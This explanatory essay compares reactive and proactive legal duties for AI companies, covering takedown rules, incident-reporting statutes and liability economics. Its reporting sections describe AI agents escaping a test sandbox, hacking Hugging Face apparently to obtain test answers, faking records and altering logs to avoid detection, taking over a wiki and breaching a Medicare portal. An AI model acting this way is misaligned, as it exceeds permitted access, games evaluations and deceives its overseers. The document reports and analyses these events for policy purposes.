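# Reactive and Proactive Duties in AI Risk Regulation

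## Two kinds of duty: responding to harm and preventing it

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence place two kinds of duty on the companies that build AI systems or run the services where people use them. A reactive duty begins once a harm has occurred or been reported. For example, a company has to take down an illegal image after somebody reports it, or tell a regulator after its AI system causes an accident. A proactive duty requires the company to look for a harm and prevent it before anyone has reported it, for example by testing a model before release or filtering its output. Lawyers often use the Latin terms *ex post* and *ex ante* for much the same distinction.

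Both kinds of duty are older than AI. A restaurant must answer for a meal that made a customer ill, and it must also keep its fridge cold whether or not anyone has fallen ill. Internet law relied mostly on reactive duties for about twenty years, while AI law now relies more on proactive ones. Under a reactive rule, much of the burden falls on victims, who have to find the harm and report it. A proactive rule moves that burden to companies, and also to users whose lawful requests a cautious company refuses.

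### One image under both duties

The two kinds of duty differ in what starts them, what the company must do, and what counts as a breach. In an invented case, a man uploads a holiday photograph of a colleague, Anna, to a chatbot that can edit pictures. He asks for a version that shows her without clothes, gets one, and posts it on a social network, where the rest of the office sees it.

Under a reactive duty, neither company has to do anything until Anna, or someone on her behalf, finds the picture and reports it. The man may have committed a crime, but that is a separate matter. Once the picture is reported, the social network must review it and, if need be, remove it, a procedure known as notice and action. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on fake nudes of members of the European Parliament, reports that recent rules in the United States and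 the United Kingdom give the network 48 hours. The network breaches the duty if it ignores the report or acts too late, but not by having shown the picture for a week beforehand, because it did not know. Lawyers call this a knowledge trigger, meaning that the company becomes liable only once it knows of the unlawful material or danger. The chatbot's developer may escape the duty altogether, since the picture is on somebody else's site and the developer has nothing to take down.

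A proactive duty begins months before the man uploads anything. It is triggered by something the company does, such as putting an image editor on the market, or something about the company, such as the number of people who use its platform. The developer has to expect that some users will ask for pictures like Anna's, try such requests itself, and build in something that stops them. If it launches the editor without doing any of this, it is in breach on the first day, even if no user ever makes such a request. Under most versions of the duty, a developer that took proper care may not be in breach, even though Anna's picture exists.

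### Four forms of proactive duty

Proactive duties vary widely in what they demand. The mildest is a duty to assess and disclose, under which a company studies a risk, records its findings and shows them to a regulator or the public. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create. Shultz and colleagues point out that these risks expressly include gender-based violence. A company breaches a duty to assess and disclose if its assessment is missing or dishonest. If that were its only duty, a developer could write "our editor will undress people on request", launch anyway and still comply. For that reason, lawmakers usually add a duty to act on the findings, as they did in the DSA.

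A duty to take reasonable preventive measures goes further. The clearest example for Anna's case is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment bans tools whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For other systems, such as a general image editor, the ban applies if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification to obtain, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against them. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.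 Anna's picture would therefore be evidence against the developer, but it would not be enough to prove a breach.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds the same logic in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications or scores credit. The provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which Teichmann compares to the safety engineering standard of "as low as reasonably practicable". The Act sets no numerical limit on what is acceptable for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, so developers, standards bodies and regulators have to work one out among themselves.

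Lawmakers and courts can also require a result, such as that a system never produce a certain output. If the output appears, the duty is breached, and having taken care is no defence. An Amsterdam court's order against Grok, the chatbot offered on the social network X, is an example. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, draw a similar contrast between duties of outcome and duties of care, and put European data protection law among the duties of outcome. They describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the results.

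Outcome duties are less strict in practice than their wording suggests. Regulators publish guidance and tend to be more lenient with firms that followed it, and Reed and colleagues conclude that the real standard is something like "due diligence", above reasonable care but short of an absolute obligation. There is some reason for this leniency with generative AI, because a developer that must guarantee that no fake nude ever appears can be sure of complying only by stopping its system from editing pictures of people at all.

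Finally, a release gate requires a company to meet a condition before releasing a system. The purest version is a licence. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes one under which a provider would have to certify that its high-risk system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before selling it. This would shift the burden of proof from the regulator, who ordinarily has to show that a product is unlawful, to the company, whose product would be unlawful until it showed otherwise. Releasing even a perfectly safe image editor without its required licence would be a breach. The AI Act has a lighter gate. Developers of high-risk systems must show that the systems meet its requirements before anyone puts them into use, often by following published standards. The EU has since postponed the obligations for those systems (Future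 of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Malgieri and Pasquale add an argument that critics of licensing sometimes overlook. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, after both had attracted users, and many who had come to rely on them were distressed. By then, leaving the products up and taking them down both caused harm. This is a good argument for deciding early, but it supports requiring approval before release only where an examiner could have found the problem by then.

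### Two kinds of mistake

A company under a reactive duty can examine a particular picture and a complaint about it, though the complaint may be wrong. A company under a proactive duty has to guess, and its guesses go wrong in two ways. A false positive is something harmless that a test or filter treats as harmful, as when the editor refuses to crop a family's beach photograph. A false negative is something harmful that a test or filter lets through, such as Anna's picture. Making a given filter stricter generally produces fewer false negatives and more false positives.

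How many mistakes of each kind a company makes depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose that 10,000 people ask the editor to alter a picture of someone and ten of them want a fake nude, a base rate of one in a thousand. Suppose the filter catches nine of those ten and wrongly blocks one in a hundred of the 9,990 harmless requests, or about 100. It then blocks about 109 requests, of which nine are harmful, so its precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is about 8 per cent. When the harm is rare, most of what even a decent filter flags may be innocent.

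When a company tests a whole model instead of a single request, a false positive means holding back a safe model and a false negative means releasing a dangerous one.

### A line of degree

Suppose the social network takes Anna's picture down and the man posts the same file from a new account the next day. Many people would expect the network to stop him, and a law could require it to keep a reported picture from being posted again. This duty looks reactive because Anna's report triggers it, but to obey it the network has to check every new upload against the reported file, including uploads nobody has complained about. Lawmakers can widen the duty by small steps, from exact copies to cropped ones, then to other fake nudes of Anna, then to fake nudes of anybody. At some point the duty no longer depends on Anna's report, but there is no obvious place to draw the line.

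Actual laws also combine the two kinds of duty. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires safeguards that prevent the images and safeguards that "correct observed or reported misuse", and its preamble counts notice and action among the possible safeguards, so a reactive procedure can be part of a proactive duty. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the AI Act's rule for businesses that use high-risk systems combines them differently. The business must suspend the system once it has reason to think that a risk exists, but it must also monitor the system and keep logs, so it has to look for the knowledge that triggers the duty to suspend. In borderline cases, it helps to ask whether the company would have had anything to do if no one had ever complained.

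### From hosts to makers

Lawmakers designed the reactive model around 2000 for internet hosts, the companies that store other people's material. In the United States, Section 512 of the copyright statute (1998) shields online services from monetary liability for their users' infringements in exchange for cooperating with copyright owners "to expeditiously remove infringing content", in the words of the Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. The European Union's *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), known as the e-Commerce Directive, applied the idea to illegal material in general. A host was not liable for what users stored with it as long as it had no actual knowledge of the illegality and acted promptly once it did. The directive also barred states from obliging such services to watch everything their users post, a rule known as the general monitoring ban. The most exact name for this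 arrangement is "knowledge-based liability", the term used in the title of Wilman (2021), *The EU's system of knowledge-based liability*.

The arrangement made sense for hosts. They had not written the pages they stored, and making them liable for every page would have pushed them to inspect everything or close. But the directive was never purely reactive, because its preamble left states free to require hosts to take reasonable care to detect and prevent certain kinds of illegal activity.

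The turn towards safety by design draws heavily on privacy law. Reed and colleagues trace it to the work of Ann Cavoukian, who argued in 2009 that engineers should build privacy into a system's architecture rather than add it afterwards. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 made that an obligation. Platform law also moved towards prevention. The DSA kept notice and action and added risk assessment for the largest platforms, while the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 required platforms to monitor content proactively and reduce the risk that illegal material spreads. Some sites fall outside the stronger duties. Shultz and colleagues examined 200 sites known for deepfake pornography and similar material, and found them small and often based outside the EU. The DSA covers such sites only through what the brief calls its "reactive notice-and-action procedure".

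These rules fit AI developers badly because developers make the output instead of hosting it. A host can fairly say that somebody else produced the picture and that it knew nothing about it, but the developer's own system generated the picture of Anna without her clothes. According to Reed and colleagues, the DSA depends on one user providing information and another requesting it, and some scholars argue that a picture a user makes with a platform's own AI tool is a joint product and so falls outside the law. The British statute has a wider definition but ran into a similar limit. When Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, investigated X over illegal AI-generated images, it could examine how X had dealt with the risk that users would come across them on the platform, but its powers did not cover the creation of images by the standalone Grok service.

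The AI Act of 2024 put duties on makers, but image generators of this sort did not fit neatly into its high-risk categories. The 2026 amendment fills part of the gap. Its ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. In it, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called removing content after the harm "not nearly enough". The amended Act leaves the DSA's provisions on host liability unchanged. In the EU, Anna could now report the picture to the social network and also complain to the authorities about the chatbot.

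Lawmakers have meanwhile turned to different dangers, those from frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them. The nearest category in the AI Act is the general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard against misuse, and monitor and report serious incidents. The feared harms include large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, which takedown notices cannot prevent.

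Prevention depends on foresight, however, and Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone has enough of it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the customer knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. Prediction is harder still when an AI agent chooses its own means to a goal. They want regulation to change from a reactive process into an "active" one, chiefly by having regulators and companies share far more information and monitor systems while they run. This overlaps with the proactive duties described here, but it is a different remedy from testing before release, and it is based on the suspicion that such tests will miss things.

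## How duties to respond work and where they fall short

A duty to respond applies after something has already happened, so companies and regulators don't have to predict it. Platforms must act on complaints about particular pictures or posts, and developers of frontier models must tell a government about serious incidents. Both duties depend on somebody noticing the harm and on the company knowing about it, and most of their failures happen because one of these conditions isn't met.

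### From complaint to appeal

Suppose Anna lives in the European Union and finds the fake nude on the social network. The DSA requires every hosting service to give her an easy electronic way to report it. Her notice should explain why the picture is illegal and include its exact web address, her name, her email address and a statement that she is acting in good faith. If a careful reviewer could tell from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the picture is illegal, the network has actual knowledge of it and loses its protection from liability unless it acts quickly.

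The DSA sets no deadline in hours, but the network must decide promptly and carefully, tell Anna the outcome, and give the man its reasons if it takes the picture down. Whichever of them loses has six months to complain to the network, which may not decide the complaint by software alone. After that, the person can go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the network, or to a court. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint and dispute steps. Larger ones must also suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices.

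Duties to respond depend heavily on whether people can use the reporting forms. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made reporting hard, with unnecessary steps and confusing design, and that their appeal systems did not let users explain themselves or supply evidence.

The United States has a narrower duty with a fixed deadline. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since 19 May 2026 has required platforms to remove such images on request. According to Playboy's guidance for users, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, a request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a short good-faith statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours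 to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies that it knows of.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. By 20 May it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. The commission also asked victims to report any platform that misses the deadline, in a consumer notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). A dozen letters are too little evidence to judge how many requests platforms receive or how often they meet the deadline.

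Congress left out most of the DSA's protections for the person who posted the image. The Act gives that person no right to an explanation or an appeal. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from liability, while one that misses the deadline on a valid request risks FTC enforcement, so a reviewer who is unsure has good reason to remove the image. Reviewers will often be unsure, because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. The Act's removal provisions also contain no penalty for sending a false request about a lawful photograph. American copyright law also works by notice, but it lets the uploader send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. The new procedure is less than seven months old, and there is little evidence yet of how often people misuse it.

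### Wrongful removals

Copyright has the longest record of duties to respond. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most of them to Google's search engine. About 4.2 per cent targeted material that did not match the copyrighted work named in the request, which would be about 4.5 million requests in the full set. Some 28.4 per cent had features that raised questions about their validity, though the researchers could not establish that each of the targeted pages was lawful. They also interviewed online services and found that some, afraid of losing their legal protection, removed nearly everything they received notices about. Uploaders rarely sent counter-notices.

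Most of these requests came from software working for large copyright owners, so the error rates may not apply to a person reporting a picture of herself. Notices can also be deliberately false. In November 2023 Google sued a group that it accused of opening dozens of accounts and sending thousands of false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to remove competitors from its search results. These cases weaken the claim that a reactive duty burdens only people who have done something worth reporting. The person a notice targets has to do the work of answering it, even though sending one takes almost no effort.

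### What AI developers must report

Reactive duties on frontier developers work differently, because the company itself makes the report. The first American law of this kind, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from the state's public records act. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

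The statute's definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

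Other legislatures have shortened the deadline. The table leaves out the testing and audit duties in the same laws.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting | Does loss of control count if nobody is hurt? | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
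| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches count | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Only if it leads to serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | Waiting for the postponed high-risk rules |
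| US FRONTIER Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | Bill only |

When the deadline starts matters as much as its length. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident. According to a legal commentary from IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher, New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The law's sponsor stressed both changes in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

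Illinois legislators sent SB 315 to the governor on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed it among three enacted state laws.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

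The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), follows New York's wording on reasonable belief but drops the requirement that someone be hurt, so stolen weights or loss of control would be enough. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had released an earlier draft with Lori Trahan that allowed 15 days (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

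### A hack that nobody had to report

The first hard case for California's definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, inside an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the environment to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Mission Local (2026), about 700 AI agents took part in the attack.

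At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The statute does exclude some safety tests, but only from the deception category, and only if they are designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests in reporting that the law excludes this kind of test. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that investigators had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs to avoid detection. The deception category therefore arguably applied, although a regulator would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

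The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the hack as a loss of control. Without such a rule, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in May, but OpenAI discussed this publicly only after Reuters reported it. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events and that OpenAI's planned voluntary framework was no substitute for wider laws.

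Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, wanted a tougher version of it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's study of how to implement the law, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It argues that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The definition of an incident is the obvious place to start, because a shorter deadline won't get an incident reported if it falls outside the definition.

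### The incentive not to look

A knowledge trigger also gives companies a reason not to look for problems, because each one they find creates a duty or a liability. Under the simplest version of the rule, a company that does not search avoids both.

Two American cases from the early internet became famous for showing that an online service could increase its legal risk by screening content. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not review what its forums carried, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory post, partly because Prodigy advertised that it screened its message boards.

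Congress answered in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. It went much further than the problem required by also shielding services from most liability for their users' posts, even posts they know about. The EU's fix in the DSA is more modest, and provides that a host does not lose its protection merely because it searches for illegal material diligently and in good faith. But if the social network's search turns up Anna's picture, the network has actual knowledge and must act, so it still has some reason to search less. The protection also does not cover every kind of law. The EU Court of Justice held in its 2025 Russmedia judgment that a marketplace could not use host immunity to escape data protection duties.

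Another remedy is to broaden what counts as knowledge. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the same court held that a host cannot plead ignorance if it was aware of facts from which a diligent business should have recognised the illegality. New York's "reasonable belief" wording has a similar effect for AI incidents. This helps against a company that has the facts and puts off drawing the conclusion, but not against one that never collects them.

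The Hugging Face hack shows why this wording matters. State attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI did not know its agent had escaped until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. According to Casar, however, OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the company let the tests continue. If the hack had been reportable, OpenAI could have argued under California's wording that it discovered the incident only when it connected the break-in to its test, while a regulator could have argued under New York's that the alerts were enough to trigger the duty to report.

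Lawmakers can also rely on information from the public and from employees. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents and forbids developers to punish certain employees who disclose serious dangers. These provisions make it harder for developers to remain unaware of problems, but outsiders can report only what they can see, and most AI testing happens inside companies.

The incentive not to look for problems is probably weaker for AI incident reports than it was for Prodigy. SB 53 penalises developers for failing to report an incident, while Prodigy faced liability for the post itself, and the state keeps the reports confidential. But a company that finds an incident may still face investigators, lawsuits and bad publicity that a competitor avoids by looking less carefully.

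### The Medicare breach

Australia's experience in 2026 shows that a deadline can fix some delays but not others. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files.

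OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, describing a "security vulnerability". Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

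Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also said investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. As far as the documents show, it did not identify the incident during the first 54 days, so a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have started until then. The deadline alone would have cut the remaining 29 days to three, removing about a third of the total delay. The rest came from the failure to detect the incident sooner, and only better monitoring could have shortened it.

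The laws in the table would not have guaranteed even that much. California's law would not have covered the breach because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act might have, but its ordinary reports go to the US Department of Commerce, so Services Australia would have had to wait for American officials to pass the news on. A useful rule would also have to tell the company whom to contact abroad, since a message to a public tip line can meet the reporting deadline and still sit unread.

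OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review in the weeks after the Hugging Face hack, when attorneys general and members of Congress were already asking questions. The review is therefore weak evidence that companies look for breaches without outside pressure. A company that skipped such a review would have had nothing to report, and skipping it would not have violated any reporting law.

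### What responding does well

Despite these faults, a reactive duty has the advantage that the reviewer works from known facts instead of guessing. In the earlier example of the image editor, the filter blocked about 100 harmless requests to stop nine harmful ones. Under notice and action, the people who made the harmless requests would get their edited photographs and would not have to explain themselves unless somebody complained about one. The network would also not have to inspect everybody's pictures, so its users would keep more of their privacy.

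Mistakes are also easier to correct under duties to respond. If a platform wrongly removes a photograph, the mistake affects one identifiable item, and the DSA entitles its owner to reasons and an appeal. A user may never learn whether a filter refused their request by mistake, and the developer may never hear about it.

Reactive duties can also deal with harms that nobody foresaw. A regulator listing required tests in 2025 might well have omitted one for whether a swarm of agents would break into another company to steal the answers to an exam. A duty to report loss of control can cover such an incident even if nobody imagined the details. The reports also give regulators facts they need to design sensible tests, such as how often agents escape.

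These advantages are greatest when victims can find the harm, reports are honest, and the company can undo most of the damage afterwards. Anna's case meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because the network does not have to act until she reports the picture, and by then her colleagues have had a week to see and save it.

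## When prevention is worth its cost

Prevention is not always the better choice, even when the damage can't be undone. A company pays for tests and filters on harmless products as well as dangerous ones, and people lose good products that a test wrongly stops. Economists have compared preventing harm with responding to it afterwards since the 1980s, using examples such as medicines, dams and toxic waste.

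### Shavell's four factors

The standard comparison comes from the economist Steven Shavell. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) compares two ways of controlling accidents: liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, and safety regulation, in which an authority sets rules for behaviour beforehand. Liability is reactive, but it can still lead to prevention, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to make its product safer before selling it. Shavell named four factors that decide whether the threat of liability is enough.

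| Factor | Liability works better when | Regulation works better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company understands the risk better than the authority | The authority understands it better, or the danger is obvious |
| Ability to pay | The company's assets cover the harm it might do | The harm could exceed its assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims know who hurt them and have enough at stake to sue | The harm is hard to trace, slow to appear or spread thinly |
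| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts have little to do | Many victims would each have to sue |

If a man chops down a tree and it hits his neighbour's garage, all four factors favour liability. No authority knows anything about the tree, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the man can probably afford to repair the garage. Asbestos is closer to the opposite case, since the cancers appear years later and may have other causes, and compensation can exceed what the company owns.

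Shavell expressed the first three rows of the table mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose a company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society does best if the company minimises x + p(x)·h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability, the company instead minimises x + p(x)·t·min(h, y), where t is the chance that somebody sues, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims might not sue, or the harm could exceed the assets, the company counts only part of the harm and takes too little care.

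A regulator can order companies to take more care. But Shavell assumed that it cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

In his numerical example, each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Liability alone did better than the best uniform standard when companies had $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing a suit, and also at $70,000 and 65 per cent. Regulation did better at $60,000 and 50 per cent.

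### Who understands the danger

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks the knowledge factor favours liability for frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that regulators understand these models less well than the companies training them, and that they must write rules before anyone has seen how a system fails, whereas a jury decides after a particular system has failed. Weil prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology, and developers would have a reason to look for new safety measures.

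However, regulators' ignorance is partly a result of the rules. The licence that Malgieri and Pasquale propose would require the developer to provide the information it holds. They suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. Licence fees could help pay for regulators, who now have far fewer resources than the companies they supervise. Officials would still need enough expertise to tell good evidence from bad.

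Liability also gives developers mixed incentives to learn about the danger. An internal memo that describes a danger is useful evidence for anyone who later sues, so liability probably discourages developers from looking, as knowledge triggers do. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability "actively perverse" in certain respects, and finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants public bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate.

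Whether the developer or the regulator knows more also depends on the harm. A developer knows how its model tends to behave, but a government's weapons experts may know much more about which instructions would help somebody make a pathogen. In Shavell's model, regulation does better than liability when the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies do not, and the companies badly underestimate it.

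### Whether the company could pay

Large developers could pay for many ordinary injuries, but not for a catastrophe. In Noema magazine, Weil gave the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the toll could be even higher.

He proposes making companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, and each victim would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages. The July break-in at Hugging Face might qualify for such an award if a court found that the same behaviour could have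 ended in catastrophe.

American courts would resist this, as Weil acknowledges. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are wary of punitive awards far above ordinary damages. Here the award would be 200 times ordinary damages. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could change both rules. He also concedes that the scheme fails if small disasters are unlikely to come before a large one, because developers would then have no reason to fear punitive damages for near misses.

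Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not release its model. He admits that this is a hybrid, and in effect it gives insurers the power to block some releases.

Insurance can also make companies more careless, because they no longer bear the whole loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, notes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, still favours an insurance mandate, but only for catastrophic risks. The mandate would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer that they own jointly, and stop any developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

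Even a company that can pay may not be able to repair the harm. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that some wrongs are too serious to compensate afterwards, and that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Larger fines can address the second problem but not the first.

### Lawsuits and their cost

Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than the effects of greenhouse gases, because they will often lead back to a particular system and its developer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, is more doubtful, since AI systems are opaque and often involve several companies in several countries. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives a patient bad advice, the local firm may well be liable, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT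 falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not go ahead.

Weil accepts that lawsuits cannot address some harms, such as political disinformation. Another example is when an open model helps a rival catch up, the rival's progress pushes a third company to hurry, and the third company releases something dangerous. In that case, nobody could plausibly sue the company that published the open model.

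In theory, courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If only one victim in four wins a case, each winner should collect four times the harm, following the general rule in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008). But a company is more likely to be unable to pay a larger award. Victims of some AI harms, such as a job applicant screened out by a biased program, may also never learn that they have a claim. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that legal scholars including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski prefer rules made in advance, partly because such rules allow society to influence how developers design a system.

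Lawsuits are expensive, too. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Liability still has a cost advantage over regulation, because courts examine behaviour only after harm has happened, while a regulator has to check companies whether or not they hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) analysed this advantage for negligence, the rule under which an injurer pays only if it was careless.

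For AI, this advantage depends on how many products a regulator would have to check. Only a few companies build frontier models, so testing each model costs little compared with the harm it might do. Checking every small application built on those models would cost far more in total, and most of these applications could do only modest harm. The cost factor therefore favours testing frontier models in advance and relying mainly on liability for small applications.

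### Using both together

Lawmakers can use regulation and liability together. Shavell found that this is usually best when liability is somewhat weak but still has some force, and that the required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone. In his example, the best standard for regulation alone required $86.12 of care. When liability was added and companies had $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing a suit, the best standard fell to $70. This standard affected only companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of paying damages led the others to take more care than it required. Where assets and the chance of a suit were lowest, liability added nothing and the best standard stayed at $86.12.

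Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Under negligence, a company often cannot know in advance how much care a court will demand. If it is almost sure of the standard, it takes slightly more care than necessary, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of losing a case. If it is very unsure, it takes too little care, because extra care reduces that chance only slightly. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with an uncertain standard, and the standard for frontier AI is similarly uncertain today.

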